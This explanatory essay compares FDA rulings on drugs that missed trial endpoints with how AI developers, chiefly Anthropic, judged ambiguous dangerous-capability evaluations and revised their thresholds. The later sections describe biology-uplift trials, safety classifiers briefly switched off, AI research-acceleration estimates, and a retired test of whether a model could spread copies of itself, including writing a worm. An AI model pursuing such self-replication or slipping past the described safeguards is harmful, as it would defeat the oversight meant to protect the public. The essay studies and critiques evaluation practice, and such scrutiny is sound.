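Biogen tested aducanumab in two large trials, with conflicting results. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The trials had the same design and about 3,300 patients in total, and the primary endpoint was the change over 78 weeks on an 18-point dementia scale. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. It then analyzed a fuller set of data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a 22% smaller decline (p = 0.012). In the other trial, patients on the high dose had declined by 0.03 points more than those on placebo.

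The FDA's neurology office considered the first trial persuasive and looked for reasons the second had failed, such as differences in how much of the drug its patients had received. The agency's statistical reviewer and the advisory committee disagreed. Ten committee members voted against treating the successful trial as primary evidence of effectiveness, none voted in favor and one was uncertain. The drug also posed a safety problem, because about a third of patients on the high dose had brain swelling visible on scans, mostly without symptoms.

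In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, but on a different basis, the drug's reduction of amyloid. It used accelerated approval, which lets it approve drugs for serious diseases on a surrogate endpoint. The FDA had told the committee that it was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the members had never debated whether amyloid was a good enough one. Three members resigned after the approval.

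Biogen had to run a confirmatory trial of aducanumab, but it discontinued the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial early, citing business priorities. Two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, met their primary endpoints with modest effects. Those results make it more likely that aducanumab had some effect, but patients who took it will probably never know whether it helped them.

Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, met its primary endpoint, but the decision still depended on how much reviewers should trust thin evidence. Its maker, Amylyx, had completed one trial, with 137 patients. Over 24 weeks, patients on Relyvrio lost 1.24 points a month on a scale of physical function, compared with 1.66 on placebo (p = 0.03). A later analysis, not planned as the main test, suggested that they also lived several months longer. FDA statisticians objected to, among other things,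 how the main analysis handled patients who died.

The advisory committee voted six to four in March 2022 that the data did not show effectiveness. The FDA took the unusual step of calling a second meeting in September, where one of its officials asked whether Amylyx would withdraw the drug if its larger trial failed. The company's co-chief executive said it would, and the committee voted seven to two in favor. The FDA granted ordinary approval that month. In March 2024 the larger trial, with 664 patients, found no benefit on the same scale (p = 0.67), and in April Amylyx withdrew the drug.

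Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. The FDA first approved it in 2023, for boys aged four and five, because it made their muscles produce a shortened version of the protein they lack. Sarepta, the manufacturer, then reported a trial of 125 boys aged four to seven. The primary endpoint was a score based on 17 movements, such as standing up and hopping. After a year, treated boys had gained 0.65 points more than boys on placebo (p = 0.24). They also did better than the placebo group on some secondary endpoints, including getting up from the floor (0.64 seconds faster) and covering ten meters (0.42 seconds faster). Both of those results had nominal p-values below 0.01, meaning the p-values were not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

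FDA reviewers recommended against broader approval. Peter Marks, who headed the agency's biologics center, overruled them, as he had in 2023. He relied on the secondary endpoints and the protein data. In June 2024 the FDA granted full approval for boys aged four or older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

Including the second group went well beyond the trial's evidence, because every boy in the trial could still walk. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. That November the FDA added its strongest type of warning and limited Elevidys to patients who can still walk. It is now harder to determine whether the drug helps those patients, because the boys in the placebo group received it after a year, and the trial no longer has an untreated group for longer-term comparison.

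### Ivonescimab's missed survival result

Summit Therapeutics tested ivonescimab in the HARMONi trial, which enrolled 438 patients whose lung cancer had a mutation in the EGFR gene and had worsened despite a targeted drug. Patients received chemotherapy with either ivonescimab or a placebo. The two primary endpoints were how long patients lived without their cancer growing and how long they lived overall.

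The drug met the first endpoint, delaying tumor growth or death by more than two months, according to Gardner's *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (2026). It narrowly missed on survival. The death rate on ivonescimab was 0.79 times the rate on placebo (the hazard ratio), with a p-value of 0.057. The FDA told Summit in 2025 that it would need a statistically significant survival benefit. The company decided to apply anyway, as BioSpace's *Summit Eyes 2025 FDA Application for Ivonescimab Despite Overall Survival Miss* (2025) reported.

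Summit had a reasonable argument about timing. Patients in North America and Europe had joined the trial late, so their median follow-up was 9.2 months at the primary analysis, while median survival across the trial was 16.8 months. By June 2026 their median follow-up had reached 23.2 months, according to Fierce Pharma's *Summit Therapeutics updates ivonescimab survival data ahead of FDA decision date* (2026). The hazard ratio was then 0.76 in the full trial, and the same among Asian patients and among Western patients, according to the summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026).

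This is better than switching outcomes, because Summit kept the outcome it had planned and collected more data on it. But repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, a company that tests it three times at the 0.05 level, with equal amounts of new data each time, has about an 11% chance of at least one significant result. Trials that plan several analyses use a stricter cutoff at each one to prevent this, but HARMONi's later analyses were outside its plan.

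On November 15, 2026, the FDA rejected the application, concluding that slower tumor growth alone did not "support a positive benefit-risk profile". Side effects don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Treatment-related side effects led 7.3% of patients to stop taking ivonescimab, compared with 5.0% for placebo, and there were four treatment-related deaths on the drug and five on placebo.

Tumor growth is a surrogate for survival here, and many cancer drugs have delayed it without helping patients live longer. HARMONi measured both in the same patients, so the FDA had less need to guess the drug's effect on survival from its effect on tumor growth. However, the survival result leaned in the drug's favor, unlike in CAST, where the surrogate improved but more patients died. A regulator could have defended approving ivonescimab. The better argument for refusing is that the FDA had stated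 its condition before Summit applied, and Summit had not met it.

More evidence is coming from other types of lung cancer. *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* (Gardner, 2026) reported in September that patients on ivonescimab had lived longer than those on Keytruda, a widely used immunotherapy. Two weeks after the rejection, Summit announced results from 603 patients in another trial against Keytruda. *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives the median time without tumor growth as 10.4 months on ivonescimab and 6.4 on Keytruda, both with chemotherapy. Survival was not yet significantly better. These results make it more plausible that ivonescimab also prolongs life in patients with the EGFR mutation, though they don't measure survival in those patients.

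### Deramiocel and the last-minute plan

Capricor's deramiocel, a therapy made from donated heart cells, raised the question of which trial plan counts. Its main trial, HOPE-3, enrolled 106 boys and young men with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, most of whom could no longer walk. The primary endpoint in the original plan was the change over a year in scores on a 42-point test of arm function. The main secondary endpoint was the change in ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat.

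Capricor rewrote the analysis plan twice after the last patient had completed the double-blind part of the trial. It finished the final version on November 24, 2025, one day before it learned which treatment each patient had received. The slides in FDA's *BLA 125842 Deramiocel (CAP-1002)* (2026) show the results under both plans.

| Outcome after 12 months | Original plan (July 2022) | Final plan, as Capricor applied it |
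|---|---|---|
| Arm function | 0.66 points better than placebo (p = 0.24) | 4.55% better than placebo (p = 0.029) |
| Ejection fraction | 0.04 percentage points worse than placebo (p = 0.97) | Better in a comparison of patients' ranks (p = 0.041) |

The switch from points to percentages gave more weight to declines in boys who started with low scores. A two-point loss is 20% for a boy who starts at 10 points but only 5% for one who starts at 40. Capricor said that patients' abilities varied too much for a comparison in points. The FDA replied that everyone knew this when the company designed the trial, and that no one has established what percentage change matters to patients. The ranked comparison was even harder to interpret, because a doctor can't tell from a difference in ranks how well a heart is pumping.

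Two patients on placebo had a large influence on the outcome. One had left the trial because of a side effect, and Capricor gave that patient the worst score recorded at that visit, under a rule it had added in December 2023 while the trial was still running. The other had taken a prohibited medicine, so Capricor discarded that patient's later data under a rule that first appeared in the final plan. Patients who left the deramiocel group, by contrast, had officially withdrawn their consent, and the analysis assumed that they would have done as well as those who stayed.

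Capricor's strongest defense was that it had fixed the final plan before unblinding, as BioPharm International (2026) reported. That would normally be a strong defense, but 60% of patients on deramiocel had treatment-related headaches, compared with 4% on placebo, so anyone who saw the side effects could often guess who had received the drug. Patients had also begun moving to a follow-up study in which everyone knowingly took deramiocel. The FDA could conclude that the blinding gave weaker protection than usual without showing that anyone at Capricor had exploited these clues.

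In July 2026, the advisory committee voted nine to three that the trial did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. AJMC (2026) describes a contentious meeting, dominated by the question of which plan should apply. Rao (2026), in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*, thought the FDA's return to the original plan seemed "draconian and overly conservative" for a rare and devastating disease. Rao also reported Capricor's complaint that the FDA had not objected when the company sent it versions of the plan. This is a fair criticism of the agency's slowness, although Capricor didn't submit the final version until it applied for approval.

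The FDA rejected deramiocel on November 20, its second refusal in sixteen months. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency publicly accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the blinding rules. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, said that the company stood behind its data and that both of its randomized trials had met their primary endpoints (pharmaphorum, *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy*, 2026). The FDA disputes that either trial met its primary endpoint. The earlier trial had only 20 patients, and Capricor changed its analysis after unblinding.

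The Duchenne drugs deramiocel and Elevidys each beat placebo in their main trials by about two-thirds of a point on a pre-specified scale, with a p-value of 0.24. The two scales measure different things. The FDA extended approval for Elevidys and refused deramiocel. BioCentury's *Capricor CRL breaks with FDA's pattern of regulatory flexibility in DMD* (2025) argued that even the first rejection of deramiocel seemed to break with a long run of flexible decisions on Duchenne.

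The evidence partly explains the difference. Sarepta relied on planned secondary endpoints that parents could understand, such as the time it takes a boy to get up from the floor, while Capricor's case depended on redefining its endpoints late. But Marks had also left the FDA by the time the agency first rejected deramiocel, and his absence very likely mattered too.

### Confirmatory trials and withdrawals

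Approving a drug on uncertain evidence is easier to defend if a better trial follows and the regulator acts on the result. The FDA's accelerated approval rules have provided for both since 1992. The agency can withdraw approval if the confirmatory trial fails or the company doesn't conduct it with due diligence.

Accelerated approval has worked unevenly. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years of follow-up, 20 of them (43%) had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Companies had withdrawn 10, and the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, some of them based on another surrogate, such as slower tumor growth.

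Drugs approved on limited evidence more broadly have a worse record. Joseph Ross, one of Johnston's co-authors, described an earlier study to RAPS. Among approvals based on a single pivotal trial, 18% later had a published double-blind, randomized trial that showed superior results on a clinical outcome, compared with 2% of approvals based on surrogate endpoints. Often nobody had published such a trial for the other drugs, and most of them had not failed one.

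Makena shows how slow the process can be even when a company does run the trial. The FDA gave this hormone injection accelerated approval in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. In a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby, 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA accepted a reduction in births before 37 weeks as a surrogate for healthier babies.

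The confirmatory trial took until 2019. It enrolled about 1,700 women and found no benefit. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of women on Makena and 11.5% on placebo, and serious problems in newborns were about equally common in the two groups. An advisory committee voted nine to seven for withdrawal in October 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawal a year later, but the company exercised its right to a hearing, which didn't take place until October 2022. The hearing panel voted fourteen to one for withdrawal, and the FDA ordered it in April 2023, about four years after the trial had failed.

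The manufacturer's defense had some merit. Most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a much lower risk of premature birth than those in the first, so the trial might have missed a benefit for American women at higher risk. But a company can make a similar argument after almost any failed confirmatory trial, because the two groups of patients are never quite alike. If the FDA had to disprove every such argument before withdrawing a drug, the burden of proof would shift from the company to the agency.

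Amylyx had publicly promised to withdraw Relyvrio if its trial failed. The trial failed clearly, and the company took less than a month to decide to withdraw the drug. The FDA was fortunate that Amylyx kept its word, because the promise was not legally binding and the drug had ordinary approval, so the agency would have found it difficult to force a quick withdrawal.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more control over accelerated approvals. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, companies must report progress every six months, and the procedure for withdrawing approval is shorter. Starting the trial first matters because patients have less reason to accept a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor. The law would not have prevented Biogen from abandoning both aducanumab and its confirmatory trial.

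### What distinguished the better exceptions

Of the approvals described here, only carvedilol's has clear support from a later trial with the right primary endpoint. Carvedilol was approved because of an unplanned result, an effect on death, which is hard to misclassify and matters to every patient. The effect remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. It also did not depend on a few patients. The main comparison excluded seven people who died during an introductory period in which everyone took carvedilol. Adding all seven to the carvedilol group would have raised its death rate only from 3.2% to about 4%, still roughly half the rate on placebo.

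For aducanumab, the FDA relied on a surrogate endpoint in place of a disputed clinical result, and two trials of the same design had contradicted each other. Biogen's explanations may have been right, but the company developed them after seeing which trial had failed, and testing them would have taken a third trial. Relyvrio's evidence was fragile in a more ordinary way, because it came from one small trial with a modest p-value. An urgent need for treatment was a good reason to accept more uncertainty, but it didn't make the evidence stronger.

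The FDA also approved Elevidys for a much broader group of patients than the trial had studied. It relied partly on doubtful evidence of benefit in boys who could walk to justify treating teenagers who could not, and the risks to those teenagers turned out to be serious. A regulator that approves a drug despite a missed endpoint could still limit the approval to people like those in the trial.

The FDA's refusal of deramiocel is easier to defend than its refusal of ivonescimab. Deramiocel's apparent benefit depended on late changes to the plan and on two patients, and under the original plan its effect on arm function was smaller than the one-point change the FDA considers meaningful. Ivonescimab's result was more coherent, so its rejection is more likely to look like a mistake later. The decision could still have been reasonable given the evidence the FDA had, but people with advanced lung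 cancer, who often have little time left, would have waited longer for an effective drug.

Researchers can't estimate the FDA's error rate from these cases, which are well known partly because people argued about them. Approvals that went wrong also attract more attention than those that went right. Mistaken rejections are harder to find than mistaken approvals, because a company whose drug was rejected often can't afford another trial. To estimate how often the FDA errs in each direction, researchers would need every application in which a drug missed its primary endpoint, including the rejected ones, and a good later trial of each drug. The rejection letters that the FDA now publishes should help them assemble the list, but for many rejected drugs nobody has a reason to pay for the trial.

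## Deciding when an AI evaluation is ambiguous or its threshold has changed

Summit Therapeutics knew before it applied that the FDA wanted a significant survival benefit, and the FDA held it to that condition. An AI developer sets its own condition, judges whether its model has met it, and can change it before the next model. Such changes are sometimes justified, but as with an amended trial protocol, it matters when the developer made the change, whether it disclosed it, and why it made it. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which has published enough about its thresholds for outsiders to challenge it.

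### Biology: safeguards without a verdict

In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, although the model's result in the acquisition trial was below the company's 2.8 threshold. The most important safeguards for biology were classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help with a weapon. Anthropic was open about overriding its threshold after seeing the result, and the override made release more burdensome. It would be suspicious if it had made release easier.

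Nine months later, introducing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described this as a general problem and wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get a clearer answer, and it judged those results ambiguous too.

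### The novice laboratory trial

That trial was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, from around Boston. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

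For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory for four hours a day and worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody showed them how to use the equipment or told them which chemicals to pick. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

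The primary endpoint, registered before the participants started, was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
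| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants who met the attendance rule | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and they chose a sample large enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. Only nine people finished, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial would have needed roughly 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

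The primary result can therefore support very different verdicts. In percentage points, the AI group did 1.4 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +7, so a developer that had set a margin of 15 points would have cleared the models. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a developer that had set a margin of 2 could not have cleared them. The models would have narrowly passed under Anthropic's 2.8 threshold for written plans, if that threshold had been applied to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, which tests whether the models help and needs no margin, so their plan doesn't specify which measure or margin to use.

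The percentage-point reading is also too lenient. When almost everyone fails the task, the two groups can't differ by much, so a developer could pass the test by choosing an impossible task.

The secondary results lean toward some benefit. The difference in cell culture was significant among people who attended regularly, though it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks, which would lower the cutoff to 0.0125. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but these comparisons are not independent, because the same participants produced all of them and someone who never starts a task is behind at every step of it. A post hoc analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

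Elicitation is another reason for caution, because a group with more practice at using AI might have got further with the same models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, which novices would have struggled to notice.

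Hong and colleagues concluded that the models did not substantially increase completion but provided a modest benefit. They considered the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory work an important lesson, and warned against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic saw no clear answer and kept its safeguards. A company that wanted to remove its safeguards could have accurately quoted the primary endpoint and omitted the trial's low statistical power.

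After the participants' part of the trial had ended, the researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, citing experimental constraints. They made the change before learning who was in which group, and they disclosed it. An independent statistician had also assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can audit the assignments. This is a good record by the standards applied to drug trials that switched outcomes, and it shows that AI researchers can run a trial to those standards. The result was still unclear because too few participants finished.

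### What number would trigger the next threshold?

Anthropic's first biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons, and its second, CB-2, covers novel ones. Once quick tests could no longer show that a model was below CB-1, the company's argument that risk was low depended on its safeguards working.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of them had not been. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the gap had lasted eleven months and that Anthropic had downgraded its own February verdict because of it. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and its new rating was still no worse than "low". Anthropic revised its verdict after the fact, but it disclosed the change, gave a factual reason and made the verdict less favorable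 to itself. Regulators would want a drug sponsor to correct its record in the same way.

Whether a model has crossed CB-2 still depends on its capability. For its model report on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic gave teams, including experts on viruses that infect bacteria, about 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, the subject of the September report, was 8.4 days. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2.

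The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", usually with good results. His complaint still seems fair, because the estimated time saved nearly doubled between the two models while feasibility stayed low, and Anthropic had not said which measure would determine the verdict. It could have registered in advance, for example, that it could no longer rule out CB-2 if any report scored 6 or more for feasibility. The exact number would be debatable, but readers of the next model report could then see how close the model had come to it.

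The 15-day estimate also needs care because it is the graders' opinion of what people could have done without the model, not a measurement. Most participants said the task would have been impossible in the time available without Mythos 5.2, but that is also an opinion, and they gave it after spending two days' working time relying on the model.

### AI research: a verdict from sixteen colleagues

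Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that does AI research, since automated research could make models more dangerous faster than people can build safeguards for them. Its October 2024 policy set this threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests. Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the model had not reached the threshold and that the risk was therefore very low.

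In May, METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

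Five of the 16 participants at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement. It saw no sign of strong pressure on the staff, but it had only summaries of the exchanges.

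METR classed the follow-up as a minor problem. It looks more serious when compared with the ADVOCATE trial, in which ChemoCentryx reopened only cases that might help its drug. Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, though some of the 11 people who gave the reassuring answer may also have misread the question. But Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in its model report, while ChemoCentryx did not disclose its first analysis.

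The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Text near the top described the survey as a main input for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR suggested neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%. These changes are easy to make, and Anthropic could also decide, before sending the survey, how many worrying answers would prevent it from clearing the model.

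METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. So the verdict was probably right, but its support came from this evidence rather than the evidence offered for it. METR also pointed out that progress could speed up dangerously without full automation, for instance if AI ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

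### From replacing a researcher to doubling progress

In July 2026 Anthropic replaced its entry-level threshold with the two criteria it uses now. The first, that a model could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers, is harder for a model to meet than the old threshold, because a model could do everything a new recruit does and still fall short. The second, a doubling of the pace of progress in AI capabilities, covers the kind of acceleration that METR thought the February argument had missed. Anthropic disclosed the change in its August risk report, but it made the change after the old tests had saturated and after a survey in which almost a third of respondents at first declined to say that a model meeting the old threshold was unlikely. The company had a sound reason to want a better measure, and it also knew that the old one was becoming uncomfortable.

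Doubling the rate of AI progress may require methods to improve more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If half of progress came from computing power, and that half didn't speed up, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If a third came from computing power, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

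Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, if labor and computing contribute equally to new methods, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much effective labor. Anthropic staff told METR in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which may correspond to only about a doubling of the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic put into production, but that share doesn't translate directly into a pace of progress either.

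Anthropic's public position changed quickly over the following months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces much of the change through successive versions of the company's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The September figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| 2026 | Document | Position |
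|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report | Acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| September | Model report on Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| November 2 | Amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly crossed by July 15 |
| November 9 | Model report on Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is "uncertain" |
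| November 10 | Prospectus, amended again | Threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

### 1.97 and the trouble with "less than two"

METR's staff read a private version of the August report, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

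Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion in August if it had used an upper confidence bound. The estimate of 1.97 was so close to two that Anthropic should have said it could not rule out having crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July, so "below two" may have been correct, but Anthropic stated it with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

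METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. The models could still have crossed the threshold, because Anthropic intends it as an early warning, to be reached before the danger arises. A company loses much of the benefit of an early warning if it treats the warning as an accusation and disputes small differences in the measurements.

The evidence for October was stronger but still imprecise. Most of the team behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) thought that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. An index that combines many benchmarks gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, the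 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

The result also depends on the baseline. AP (2026) reported the finding as twice the speed of a year earlier, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. A company that chose its baseline period after seeing the curve could make the ratio larger or smaller, much as Capricor's percentages did for arm function.

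It is also uncertain whether AI caused enough of the speed-up to count. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, though it thought AI was helping to sustain the faster pace. By October, METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the share.

Readers can't check much of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. That is a real concern for a threshold about speed, but the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgment.

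### The objection to the Mythos 5.2 verdict

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days after METR's assessment, the report on Mythos 5.2 still said that the model had not met the threshold. Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate of about 1.9, possibly as high as 3. Mowshowitz had complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August document conceded similar objections without changing its conclusions.

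Anthropic can answer that a model report covers one model, whereas the prospectus covers the company's overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But this threshold concerns a trend across models, and it isn't clear what it means for a single model to meet or miss it. Someone who read only the model report would have got a different impression from an investor who read the prospectus a day later. The new determination was public, but it was in a document that safety researchers don't normally have to read, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

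The reasoning in the prospectus is better than the decision to put it there. Under the policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold by either observing a doubling or expecting one, and the company acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. A benchmark trend reflects research that has already taken place, so a company that waits for a conclusive trend will make its safety decision late. Acting on a forecast is defensible when a threshold is meant as an early warning, and here doing so went against the company's earlier, more comfortable position.

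The consequences of the determination are less clear. The policy describes plans for this stage, such as recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. When a drug misses its endpoint, the sponsor at least knows that approval is in doubt. Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold before it had worked out everything that would follow, and it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

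### The autonomy criterion of 2023

Anthropic had retired a numerical threshold before. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, included a test of whether a model could gather resources and spread copies of itself without human help. If the model succeeded on at least half of a set of tasks, such as writing a worm that spreads to vulnerable computers, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. The test was close to a rule-out criterion because the policy specified the tasks, the score and the consequence.

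In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that criterion with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but would not automatically trigger the stricter safeguards. Anthropic announced the change and added the threshold for AI research at the same time. There was a reasonable case for the change. AI research is arguably a more direct route to catastrophe than a model copying itself, and a model could pass half of a short task list and still be unable to survive for long on its own.

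The timing is harder to judge. One week after revising the policy, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was noticeably better at programming than its predecessor. The staff who revised the policy may well have known how capable the new model was. That doesn't show that the model would have crossed the old threshold, or that anyone changed the threshold to let it through, but outsiders can't rule out either possibility from the dates alone.

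A developer could remove most of this doubt by running the retired test once more on the next model and publishing the score next to the new verdict. The FDA's presentation on deramiocel similarly showed the results under both the original and the final analysis plans. If both tests led to the same verdict, nobody would need to argue about the developer's motives for changing the test. If they didn't, the developer would have to explain why the new measure was better, which it should be able to do if the change was sound.

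### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have also acted on ambiguous results. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The next month Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and added safeguards while it continued testing. OpenAI made the same kind of announcement about Astra in August 2026, and further tests supported the precaution within weeks.

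OpenAI has also dropped a measured outcome entirely. Its first framework tracked persuasion, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o at medium risk in that category. The April 2025 version removed the category and left persuasion to OpenAI's usage rules and other policies. OpenAI made the change after seeing results, but it disclosed the change, and a medium rating had not prevented a release, so the company had little to gain by avoiding one. A drug sponsor that dropped a secondary endpoint in this way would need to explain the decision, but probably would not have done anything wrong.

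Google allows itself to adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it. This deserves more suspicion, because the developer already knows the model's result when it changes the threshold. There may be good reasons for a change, for example if a test turns out to contain faulty questions. At a minimum, Google could have someone who hasn't seen the model's score decide whether the reason is good enough, and publish the score along with the old and new thresholds.

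### When a fixed line would do worse

These cases also show why developers resist committing to numerical thresholds. A fixed score on an automated test of AI research would probably have stopped being informative, as LAB-Bench did, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most such tests by February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

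Better tests take time. The novices in the laboratory trial finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's first risk report on Opus 4.6. Participants had mostly used models such as Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Two newer models came out during the trial's eight weeks, and the researchers added them partway through. A rule against reaching a verdict before such a study ends would either stop releases for months or leave the newest model without a verdict.

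A strict threshold can also delay protection. Anthropic would have released Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards if it had relied on the 2.8 threshold alone, and it might still be waiting for a longer trend if its rule had counted only observed acceleration.

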